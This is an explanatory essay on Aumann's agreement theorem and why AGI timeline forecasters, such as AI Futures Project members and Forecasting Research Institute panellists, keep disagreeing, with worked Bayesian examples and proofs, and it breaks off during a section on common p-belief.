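# Aumann's Agreement Theorem and Persistent Disagreement over AGI Timelines

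## What AGI timeline forecasters disagree about

The mathematician Robert Aumann published his agreement theorem in 1976. It applies to two people who start with the same probabilities and revise them correctly as they learn things, even if they learn different things. Aumann proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The usual summary is that such people cannot agree to disagree.

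Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work) seem to disagree persistently, even though they publish their probabilities and read and answer one another's arguments. Their dates remain years apart, and in some cases decades. Even forecasters who work together disagree. When the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published an update in August 2026, its members Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each gave a different forecast. A reader asked in the comments whether they were "mostly failing to persuade each other", and added that if the members could not persuade one another, studying their work would probably not change an outsider's mind much either.

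Aumann's theorem concerns two people's probabilities for the same event, but AGI timeline forecasters may be predicting different events. We should rule out that possibility before concluding that one of the theorem's conditions fails for them or that some of them reason badly.

### Timelines, priors and posteriors

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI, or some stated milestone on the way to it, arrives. The year people quote is usually the median of that distribution, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Two forecasters can share a median of 2040 while one puts nearly all the probability within a few years of that date and the other spreads it over a century. A forecaster may also assign some probability to AGI never arriving.

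Timelines change with evidence, and the standard account of how they ought to change is Bayes' rule. Let A be an event, say "AGI arrives by the end of 2035", and let E be a new piece of evidence, say an AI system that finishes a month-long software project unaided. The probability that a person gives to A before taking E into account is the prior, P(A). The probability afterwards is the posterior, P(A | E). Bayes' rule connects them:

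P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% prior that AGI is on course for 2035. She thinks such a project would have an 80% chance of succeeding by now if AGI were on course for 2035, and a 40% chance if it were not. If the project has succeeded, her posterior is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%. A second forecaster accepts the 80% and the 40% but starts with a 10% prior, so his posterior is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. Neither has made a mistake, and they interpret the same evidence in the same way, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 28.

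In the theorem, "prior" has a stricter sense: the probabilities a person would give to every possible state of the world before conditioning on any of their own information. The posterior is what they hold after conditioning on all of it. The 30% and the 10% already reflect years of reading, so they are posteriors in this sense, and nobody can simply look up the priors behind them.

Most of the evidence in dispute is public, and people who follow the debate know the arguments on both sides. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) lays them out in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. People who expect AGI soon argue that AI systems are reaching top scores on one test after another and completing longer and longer tasks, that training runs can still get bigger, and that AI may take over AI research and so speed up everything else. People who expect it later reply that tests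 measure whatever is easy to score, that real jobs don't divide neatly into separate tasks, and that automated researchers might stall for lack of computing power or data.

### Two forecasts of two events

The later of two prominent 2026 forecasts appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The survey covers AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists and, assuming this happens, the year.

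The survey set a high bar for AGI. The system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that a system has met this bar. Conditional on that, the median expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median year of 2047.

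Other definitions are much less demanding. OpenAI's, which Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, is a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", and AI could reach "most" many years before "every". The target also varies slightly within the one post, where a footnote describes it as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder in one respect, since the system must beat the best people rather than the 90th percentile, and easier in others, since it drops the price limit and the requirement to cover every occupation.

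Because the question depends on the panel's verdict, panellists must also predict when their colleagues will agree that the technology has arrived. A panellist who expects the technology in 2035, and expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040. Surveyors can make mistakes with this kind of question too. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post presenting the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, needed revising after an error over a question that asked panellists to predict what the panel would say.

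The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The group's stand-in for AGI is a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

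In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly and that its forecasts now assume AI progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government stepping in to slow it down, for instance. The members admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for such slowdowns, but some members had been forecasting without that adjustment, so they may not all have been forecasting quite the same thing. Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He got 70% and nearly 90% from the group's model but thought those figures too confident, partly because the model's input data are rough and partly because there may be obstacles that nobody has listed.

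The medians of mid-2028 and 2050 are compatible because they are for different events. One person could hold both by expecting AI to automate software engineering first and to take two more decades to automate law, medicine, management and the rest. Aumann's theorem allows one person's probability for A to differ from another's probability for B. A probability for A assuming that no one slows AI down is likewise a different quantity from an unconditional probability for A.

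Differences in wording can look like disagreement about AGI timelines. In 2022 the same institute ran a four-month tournament in which 169 forecasters exchanged arguments about long-run risks. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI timelines with the institute, reports that in a follow-up survey 78 superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or an equally profound change. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. During the tournament, about thirty superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. This was the highest of the three probabilities, even though the question had the earliest date. The survey and tournament groups were not identical, so no individual was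 necessarily inconsistent, but a reader who saw the figures without the definitions would take them for disagreement.

Even one person's forecasts can be hard to compare over time, because they may also concern different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. Its only evidence for 2018 is the 30% chance he gave on a forecasting site to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. It converts this into a median of roughly 2070 for TED-AI, but warns that the site's question might resolve before TED-AI arrives.

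### Removing the conditions

Arithmetic can correct some of this. The panel's 2050 date is the median of a distribution that assumes the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives a 20% chance that this won't happen, so multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional probability.

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that condition |
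|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The median expert therefore gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, on the survey's definition. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the year around 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives 40% by 2047.

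These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to the first question may not have the median answer to the second. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the experts' own unconditional probabilities for 2050 are 19%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. Multiplying the medians would have been exact if the experts had ranked in the same order on both questions, with the one most confident of AGI also expecting it soonest. That ordering is plausible because the arguments for early arrival are mostly arguments for arrival as well, so 40% is probably not far off for the actual panel, though confirming this would require the individual answers.

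The condition on the other forecast is harder to remove, because the AI Futures members do not give a probability that AI will go at full speed. If A is reaching the milestone by a given date and S is the full-speed case, then P(A) = P(S) × P(A | S) + P(not S) × P(A | not S). Removing the condition can therefore only push their dates later, provided that a slower world reaches the milestone later. Both headline years, 2028 and 2050, are earlier than the unconditional years would be.

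We can work out what Kokotajlo would have to believe for the full-speed condition to account for the whole gap. I use TED-AI as the milestone because it is much closer to the panel's AGI than the Automated Coder is. A reader commenting on the August update quotes Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI as November 2028. The same reader notes that his median for a lesser milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is a month later, so the figure is accurate to within a few months at best. Now suppose that, without the condition, Kokotajlo agrees with the median expert that the chance by 2039 is 20%. Since he gives TED-AI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 at full speed, he must give full speed a probability of 40% or less. He must also believe that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2039 in fewer than one in five of the slower worlds. That falls to at most one in eight if he gives full speed 20%,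 and to none if he gives it 40%. The true ceiling is lower than 40%, because his full-speed distribution keeps adding probability after 2028.

That would be a strange belief. A world that falls slightly short of the technical maximum would reach TED-AI slightly later, and only a severe and lasting slowdown would delay it by eleven years. The panel's extra requirements might explain some of the difference, but they seem unlikely to explain a decade of it. A company could keep such a system to itself for a while or charge more than the survey's price limit, or the panel could be slow to be convinced.

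### The gap on a single question

A cleaner test uses a quantity that experts and superforecasters have both forecast under one definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures "time horizons", the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate. Length here means the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

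Eight hours is about 2.4 doublings from there. In April Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months, and extending the line at either rate reaches eight hours in early 2027. The median expert's date is still about three years later, even though the definition is METR's in both cases and no government is likely to make much difference within ten months. Results since April favour the faster side, at least on this measure. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters.

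The panel's experts normally disagree even when they answer identically worded questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the total variation in expert forecasts into uncertainty within each expert's own distribution and differences between experts. Across all the questions, each accounts for roughly half. Aumann's theorem allows any amount of uncertainty within each expert's distribution, provided that the experts' distributions are the same, but the differences between experts should vanish if the theorem's conditions held. The split covers all the panel's questions, so differences between experts could account for a larger or smaller share on the AGI question alone. Experts can also read the same wording differently.

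The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. One question asked for the probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that after four months of discussion, the median was 20.5% among superforecasters and 45.5% among experts. Only about thirty superforecasters and at most fifteen experts answered, so both medians are uncertain, but the 25-point gap is probably too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

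Kokotajlo and Lifland come closer to sharing everything than any of these groups. They forecast the same milestone, work in the same small organisation and use the same model, which turns a forecaster's inputs into a date for the Automated Coder. After the April update a reader asked why they still differed, and Lifland worked out the answer in a comment on the AI Futures Project's page. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the model gives June 2028. Replacing his 4-month doubling time with Lifland's 4.5 months moves the date to October 2028. They also differ on how long the 80% time horizon must be before a company could do without its engineers. Kokotajlo's median is one year of human work, and Lifland's is 125 years. Using Lifland's figure for this as well moves the date to December 2029, almost exactly the date that his own full set of inputs gives.

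One input accounts for fourteen of those eighteen months, and it is not obvious whether the disagreement behind it is about facts or definitions. Lifland thinks Kokotajlo requires a lower success rate from the AI, which seems to be a factual dispute about how reliable an AI must be before its owner can do without people checking its work. Lifland also mentions that they differ over how to count the time for tasks that many people do in parallel. Two people could agree on every fact about a project that takes twenty engineers a month and still disagree about whether it is a one-month or a twenty-month task.

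Another reader objected that no company ever really faces the choice the milestone describes, between its engineers and its AI. Laying off every engineer could be a catastrophe for the company, a setback it could survive, or something it had already done to save money, and the definition doesn't specify which of these counts. The reader argued that if Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about whether the milestone had arrived, nothing they could observe would settle it. One of the authors conceded the weakness and said that the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. So two forecasters who use the same sentence may still have somewhat different events in mind, and some of the fourteen months may be a verbal disagreement.

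The remaining source of disagreement is the gap between the model's output and the dates the two men endorse. Lifland's median in April was mid-2030, more than half a year later than the model gave with his inputs. He guessed that the biggest difference between them outside the model was "a pure vibes-level difference". It feels natural to Kokotajlo that progress in coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

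## The theorem, its proof and a worked example

Kokotajlo and Lifland still give different dates for AGI after identifying the inputs they disagree on. Whether the agreement theorem rules this out depends on what Aumann assumed in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, and most of the effort goes into defining knowledge and common knowledge precisely enough for the arithmetic to apply.

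### States and information partitions

Aumann's model has a finite set of states. Each state specifies everything relevant to the question, and exactly one state is true. An event is the set of states in which it happens. The prior gives every state a positive probability.

Suppose that Alice works at a laboratory that has been testing a new training method, and that Bob has friends at a rival laboratory. Both want to forecast whether AGI will arrive by 2035. They start out thinking that there are four equally likely states:

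- State 1: the method at Alice's laboratory works, and AGI arrives by 2035.
- State 2: the method works, but progress stalls for other reasons and AGI does not arrive by 2035.
- State 3: the method fails, the rival has nothing better, and AGI does not arrive by 2035.
- State 4: the method fails, but the rival has a different one that produces AGI by 2035.

The event "AGI by 2035" is the set {1, 4}, and its prior probability is 1/2. Alice has since learned whether her laboratory's method works, and Bob has learned whether the rival has a method that will achieve AGI. The true state is 1, but neither of them knows it.

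An information partition represents what a person has learned by dividing the states into cells. The person knows which cell contains the true state but cannot distinguish between states within that cell. Alice's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. A person knows an event if every state in their cell belongs to it. In state 1, Alice knows that the method works because it works in both states of her cell. She does not know whether AGI will arrive by 2035, because it does so in state 1 but not in state 2.

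Each person's posterior is the probability of the event within their cell. In state 1, Alice's is 1/2, and it would also be 1/2 if her cell were {3, 4}. Bob's is 1/3, since AGI arrives in one of the three states he considers possible, and it would be 1 in state 4. Their posteriors differ in state 1 even though they have the same prior and neither has made a mistake.

Using partitions requires some assumptions about knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry lists five axioms that all hold exactly when people's information forms a partition. Three of them will matter later: people know only true things; if they know something, they know that they know it (positive introspection); and if they don't know something, they know that they don't (negative introspection).

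### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of students who arrive for a class, each having heard that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge, since everyone now knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

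In state 1, Alice's and Bob's probabilities are mutual knowledge before either of them has spoken. Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2, and Bob's probability is 1/3 in both, so she knows his probability. Bob knows Alice's because it is 1/2 in all four states. But Bob cannot rule out state 3, where Alice could not rule out state 4, in which Bob's probability would be 1. So Bob does not know that Alice knows his probability. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) use a similar example to show why mutual knowledge of the posteriors is not enough for the theorem.

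Common knowledge involves an endless series of statements about who knows what, but we can check it with a finite test. We start with the true state and add every state that Alice or Bob cannot rule out there. We then add every state that either of them could not rule out in those states, and continue until there is nothing left to add. From state 1, Alice's cell adds state 2 and Bob's adds state 3. Alice's cell at state 3 then adds state 4, so the test reaches all four states.

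Alice knows that Bob knows an event exactly when the event happens in every state reachable by moving once within Alice's cell and then once within Bob's. Longer statements of the same form correspond to longer chains of moves, so all of the statements are true exactly when the event happens in every state reachable by any chain.

The set of reachable states is the smallest set containing the true state that is both a union of Alice's cells and a union of Bob's cells. Dividing all the states in this way gives the finest common coarsening, or meet, of the two partitions. Aumann defined an event as common knowledge in a given state if the event contains the cell of the meet to which that state belongs. According to the encyclopedia, the sociologist Morris Friedell had already given a set-theoretic account of common knowledge in 1969.

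A more recent paper, *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025), defines common knowledge using self-evident events. An event is self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it happens, as with a public announcement, and a fact is common knowledge if some true self-evident event implies it. In the example, the only self-evident event is the set of all four states. Alice's 1/2 is common knowledge because she would give it in any of them, but Bob's 1/3 is not, because he would give a different number in state 4. The theorem therefore does not apply yet, so Alice and Bob can differ.

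### The proof

Let μ be the common prior, E the event, and M the cell of the meet that contains the true state. The theorem states that if it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for E is a and Bob's is b, then a = b. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* also gives in full, has four steps.

1. M is a union of Alice's cells, say H₁, H₂, …, Hₖ, and these do not overlap. Since Alice's posterior is common knowledge, it is a throughout M, so μ(E | Hⱼ) = a for each of the cells.
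2. By the definition of conditional probability, μ(E ∩ Hⱼ) = a × μ(Hⱼ) for each cell.
3. Add these equations together. The cells make up M without overlapping, so the left-hand sides add up to μ(E ∩ M) and the right-hand sides to a × μ(M). Dividing by μ(M), which is positive, gives a = μ(E | M).
4. M is also a union of Bob's cells. The same three steps with his cells and his posterior give b = μ(E | M). Therefore a = b.

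The third step is the important one, and Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) proves it separately as a lemma. If an event has the same conditional probability in each of several non-overlapping sets, it has that probability in their union as well, because its probability in the union is a weighted average of its probabilities in the sets.

Bob's possible posteriors differ. He has a 3/4 chance of landing in the cell where he says 1/3 and a 1/4 chance of landing in the cell where he says 1. They average out to his prior, 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, as they must for anyone who conditions correctly. If he were going to say 1/3 whatever he learned, his prior should already have been 1/3, which would differ from Alice's. Similarly, when a person's posterior is common knowledge, that person would give the same number in every state in M, so the number must equal the prior probability given M.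 Alice and Bob have the same prior and the same M, so their posteriors must be equal.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

Aumann's theorem covers the static case, in which the posteriors are already common knowledge. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) contrasts this with the dynamic case, in which people reach common knowledge by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) analysed the dynamic case in *We Can't Disagree Forever*. Two people take turns announcing their current probability for the event, without mentioning any evidence. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have given a different number.

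Here is the conversation in state 1, with Alice speaking first.

1. Alice says 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would have said 1/2 in any state.
2. Bob says 1/3. In state 4 he would have said 1, so this rules out state 4 publicly.
3. Alice says 1/2 again. In state 3 she would now have known that the state was 3, since Bob's number had removed state 4, and she would have said 0. Her 1/2 therefore rules out state 3.
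4. Bob is left with states 1 and 2, and he moves from 1/3 to 1/2.

The conversation changes what Bob knows, even though both people knew both numbers at the start. Alice learns nothing new about the world from Bob's 1/3, since she had already ruled out state 4, but Bob now knows that she has ruled it out. Before he spoke, she would have said 1/2 in both state 1 and state 3, so he could not use her number to tell them apart. Afterwards she would say different numbers in the two states, so he can tell them apart when she repeats 1/2.

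The conversation goes differently in other states.

| True state | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | AGI by 2035? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Alice and Bob always end in agreement, but in states 1 and 2 they agree on 1/2 without being any closer to knowing the answer. In state 1 Bob moves all the way to Alice's number, and in state 3 they start at 1/2 and 1/3 and both end at 0, below either starting number, so they are not meeting halfway. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* stresses that the process is nothing like haggling over a price. Each person asks what the other must have seen to give that number.

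That inference can change the estimates even of two people who already agree. In an example from the review, a coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen independently at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says 90%, Benjamin works out that she saw heads too. Her estimate gives him new evidence if she saw the other flip, but not if she saw the same one. Allowing for both possibilities, he raises his estimate to about 94%. Forecasters who both give AGI a 90% chance by some date would need to make the same calculation, because their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently than if they both read the same few papers.

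Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the conversation must end in agreement whenever the two people have a common prior and finite partitions. An announcement that would be informative in some state splits one of the listener's cells. With finitely many states, only finitely many splits are possible, so eventually both people speak and neither partition changes. Bob could then have predicted Alice's number from his own cell, whatever the state, and she could have predicted his from hers. Each number is therefore constant over every cell of the meet, which makes both numbers common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem implies that they are equal. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) recovers the result for conversations in which timing frictions prevent common knowledge of the usual kind.

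The conversation may not appear to be converging. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed arbitrarily long examples in which the two people repeat the same conflicting numbers until the last step, when they agree. Forty years later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that almost any sequence of numbers could begin a rational conversation.

Suppose there are twenty equally likely states, and AGI arrives by 2035 in eighteen of them. Alice has learned nothing, so she says 90%. Bob knows more. In seventeen states he would be certain that AGI arrives by 2035, and in one he would be certain that it doesn't. He cannot tell the remaining two apart, and AGI arrives by 2035 in only one of them. The true state is one of those two, so Bob says 50%. Alice then knows that he isn't certain either way, which rules out the other eighteen states and takes her from 90% to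 50% in one step. With a different mix of the states in which Bob is certain, Alice could have started at any other number.

The general proof works backwards from the end of the conversation. For each earlier announcement, it adds states in which the other person would have been certain. The only restriction is that if someone announces a probability of 0 or 1, the other person must agree at once. Otherwise, any sequence of probabilities is possible. In one of the paper's examples, each person announces 1/4 twice, so they seem to agree, and then both announce 3/4.

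It follows that nobody can prove from a list of published AGI forecasts, however erratic or stubborn, that the forecasters have reasoned badly. But this does little to vindicate them. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could choose whatever states and partitions produced the required numbers, and a defender of the forecasters would have to explain why their real information might be arranged like that. The result also holds only for finite lists, because a rational conversation that went on forever would have to reach agreement at some point and stay there.

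### Agreement without pooling information

Two people who have reached agreement may still have useful information they haven't shared. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin and look only at their own. Alice's probability that the coins match is 1/2 whether she sees heads or tails, and so is Bob's. These probabilities are common knowledge before either of them speaks, and they are equal, as Aumann's theorem requires. Alice and Bob would learn nothing by repeating "1/2" to each other, but if they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the coins match.

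Something similar could happen with AGI. Suppose AGI will arrive by 2035 if and only if the best algorithm runs well on the kind of chip that becomes plentiful, and that there are two equally likely kinds. Alice knows which kind will be plentiful, and Bob knows which kind the algorithm needs. Both put the probability at 1/2, so a survey would count them as two experts in complete agreement.

In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet take an event and two people's information as given and ask whether some common prior would make it common knowledge that the posteriors are equal. Such a prior exists if and only if there is a non-empty finite set of states, F, where it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether the event happens, and where this remains so when F itself becomes common knowledge. In the coin example, the set of all four outcomes qualifies. The AGI example has no such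 set at the start, because in state 4 Bob would be able to tell whether the event happens. Once the conversation has publicly ruled out states 3 and 4, the set {1, 2} qualifies.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis called cases like the coins rare. They showed that, with probability 1, a single exchange of numbers brings two people to the posterior they would reach by sharing all their information. The forum review explains why with dice. If Alice and Bob each roll a fair die, and the event is that they get the same number, both say 1/6 whatever they roll. Suppose instead that the dice are very slightly unfair, and the six faces have chances of 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17.0%. A person who rolls the last face gives a probability of 17.0% for a match, and no other face leads to that number, so the number reveals the roll. Two different bodies of evidence almost never lead to exactly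 the same probability unless the set-up forces them to.

I doubt that this applies to AGI forecasts. The argument depends on people announcing exact probabilities and on listeners knowing which evidence would produce which number. In the loaded dice example, rounding every number to the nearest five percentage points would hide the roll completely. Forecasters often round this way, and a median year of 2030 is compatible with many different kinds of evidence, so they would probably learn far more from each other's reasons than from each other's numbers.

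### What the theorem assumes

Aumann's one-sentence statement mentions a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors. The model also has other assumptions built into it, and the conversation requires one or two more. Together they are:

1. Both people are forecasting the same event.
2. They have the same prior, and it is common knowledge which prior that is.
3. Their posteriors are common knowledge.
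4. Each of them conditions the prior correctly on what they have learned, and this is common knowledge.
5. Everything they have learned is true, and this is common knowledge.
6. Anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and this is common knowledge.
7. They have a shared model of who could know what, so the partitions are themselves common knowledge.
8. In a conversation, each reports their actual probability, and the other knows that they do.
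9. There are finitely many states, and everyone sees every logical consequence of what they know.

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Lederman showed that conditions 2, 4, 5 and 6 must be common knowledge, not merely true. Otherwise, two people can share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's probabilities and still disagree.

In one of his examples, two people, Evens and Odds, each give the probability that a fair die has landed on an even number. Evens learns whether the number is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, and always says 1/2. Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. On a low number, Odds has the same prior as Evens and says 1/3. On a high number, that prior would lead him to say 2/3, but in those states he has a different prior, under which a 5 is four times as likely as any other face, so he says 1/3 again. It is therefore common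 knowledge that Evens says 1/2 and Odds says 1/3.

Suppose the die lands on 1. Odds and Evens then have the same prior but still disagree, because it isn't common knowledge that they share it. Odds cannot rule out a 3, and if the die had landed on 3, Evens could not have ruled out a 4, where their priors differ. So Odds knows that they share a prior but doesn't know that Evens knows it. Two AGI forecasters could likewise weigh evidence in exactly the same way and be unable to establish this between them, so a public disagreement alone doesn't show that two people have different priors. Lederman also showed that common knowledge of sharing a prior doesn't guarantee agreement if the two people lack common knowledge of which prior it is.

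Condition 6 is positive introspection. Lederman notes that the theorem still holds for people who lack negative introspection, provided they meet the other conditions, but it can fail without condition 6. Suppose there are three equally likely states, a, b and c, and AGI arrives by 2035 only in b. Bob has learned nothing, so his probability is 1/3. Alice considers a and b possible if the state is a or b, and b and c possible if the state is c. Her probability is 1/2 in every state, so both probabilities are common knowledge, yet they differ. In state c Alice knows that the state isn't a, but she doesn't know that she knows this, because she can't rule out b, where she wouldn't know it. The proof fails at its third step because b belongs to both of Alice's possible sets of states, so adding the sets together counts it twice. If Alice had positive introspection and lacked only negative introspection,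 her sets could still overlap, but a more careful proof would reach Aumann's conclusion. The theorem fails even if the true state is a, where nothing is wrong with Alice's knowledge, because she might have been in c.

False information has a similar effect. Suppose Bob trusts a source that would report a decisive breakthrough whether or not there had been one. Alice knows this about the source and has no information of her own. Bob is certain of the breakthrough, Alice gives it a probability of 1/2, and each knows the other's probability. They disagree even when the report is correct, because Bob would have believed it even if it were false.

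The finite number of states is probably harmless here. Lederman notes that counterexamples exist with infinitely many states, but they require an endless sequence of ever more precise states of knowledge, and he doubts such situations are common enough to explain public disagreement. The assumption that people see every consequence of what they know is much less realistic. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that a weaker version of condition 3, common knowledge, still rules out substantial disagreement.

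Conditions 7 and 8 concern how people interpret a number when they hear it. Bob could rule out state 3 only because he knew that Alice would have identified it after his own announcement. If he had not known what she could learn from her work, he would have learned nothing from her announcement of 1/2. A forum post, *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, includes common knowledge of the partitions in its statement of the theorem. One can always enlarge the set of states so that each state also specifies who has learned what, but then Alice and Bob need a common prior over the enlarged set. Real forecasters rarely have anything like this. Someone outside an AI company who hears that an employee expects AGI by 2029 has to guess what the employee has seen, and also what the employee would have said after seeing something less impressive.

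Honesty matters for the same reason. Suppose Bob suspects that Alice would say 1/2 whatever she knew, because her employer wants her to. Her second 1/2 then gives him no reason to rule out state 3, so he stays at 1/3 and she stays at 1/2. They have common knowledge of what each has said, but Bob doesn't know what Alice believes.

The conversation can stall in the same place if both are honest but Bob is inattentive. In a separate article, Geanakoplos observes that people often fail to notice when nothing happens, and often take a signal at face value and miss what it implies. When Alice repeats her 1/2, nothing seems to have happened, but the repetition is Bob's only evidence that the state is not 3. If he ignores it, they remain at 1/2 and 1/3 however many times they repeat themselves. The theorem still holds because Bob's 1/3 is not common knowledge in Aumann's sense, since he has not ruled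 out a state in which Alice would have said 0 and he would have done the same. To a listener, they would seem to be two people with the same prior who had exchanged honest opinions and agreed to disagree.

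## Whether the forecasts are common knowledge

If the forecasters' probabilities are not common knowledge, they can differ without contradicting Aumann's theorem, even when the forecasters share a prior and reason perfectly. Lederman mentions this explanation for disagreement but sets it aside. His examples of people who know one another's opinions are scientists who have argued in person and in print for decades, and jurors who have debated a long trial. Many theorists would count such opinions as common knowledge, although Lederman himself suspects that common knowledge is rarer than people claim. AGI forecasters who publish and answer one another closely resemble his scientists.

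### What a published forecast makes public

The theorem requires two people's probabilities for the same event, and published medians do not supply them. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Kokotajlo therefore gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by mid-2028, but Lifland's probability for the same event could have been 45% or 5%.

The argument does not need the exact forecasts to be common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge only that Alice gives AGI by 2030 a probability of at least 50% and Bob gives it at most 20%. Let M be the set of states that common knowledge leaves open. Alice gives at least 50% in each of her cells within M, so the prior probability of AGI by 2030 given M, which is an average of those numbers, is at least 50%. The same averaging over Bob's cells makes it at most 20%, which is a contradiction. People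 with a common prior therefore cannot have common knowledge that their probabilities lie on opposite sides of some figure, however vaguely they state them. Lederman notes that the theorem also covers people whose opinions are ranges. If a set of priors represents each person's opinion, the theorem applies to every prior in the set.

Forecasts also go out of date, so someone who reads the April figures in October may not know Kokotajlo's current view. But the AI Futures Project's timelines shortened only slightly between April and August, and a reader who is unsure of his current median by several months can still be confident that it falls well before 2040. A reader with old figures could therefore miss a small disagreement, but not one of decades.

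The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 describes a group and may not be any panellist's own forecast. A panellist may never have read the AI Futures forecasts, and Kokotajlo cannot know which panellists have. When people have not seen each other's forecasts, those forecasts are not common knowledge, and the theorem does not limit how far apart they can be.

### Common p-belief

Most pairs of forecasters fall somewhere between total ignorance of each other's views and common knowledge of them. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced a way to measure how close a group is to common knowledge. A person p-believes an event if they give it probability at least p. An event is evident p-belief if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. A fact is common p-belief if some evident p-belief event has happened and, whenever that event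 happens, everyone p-believes the fact. When p is 1, common p-belief is essentially common knowledge.

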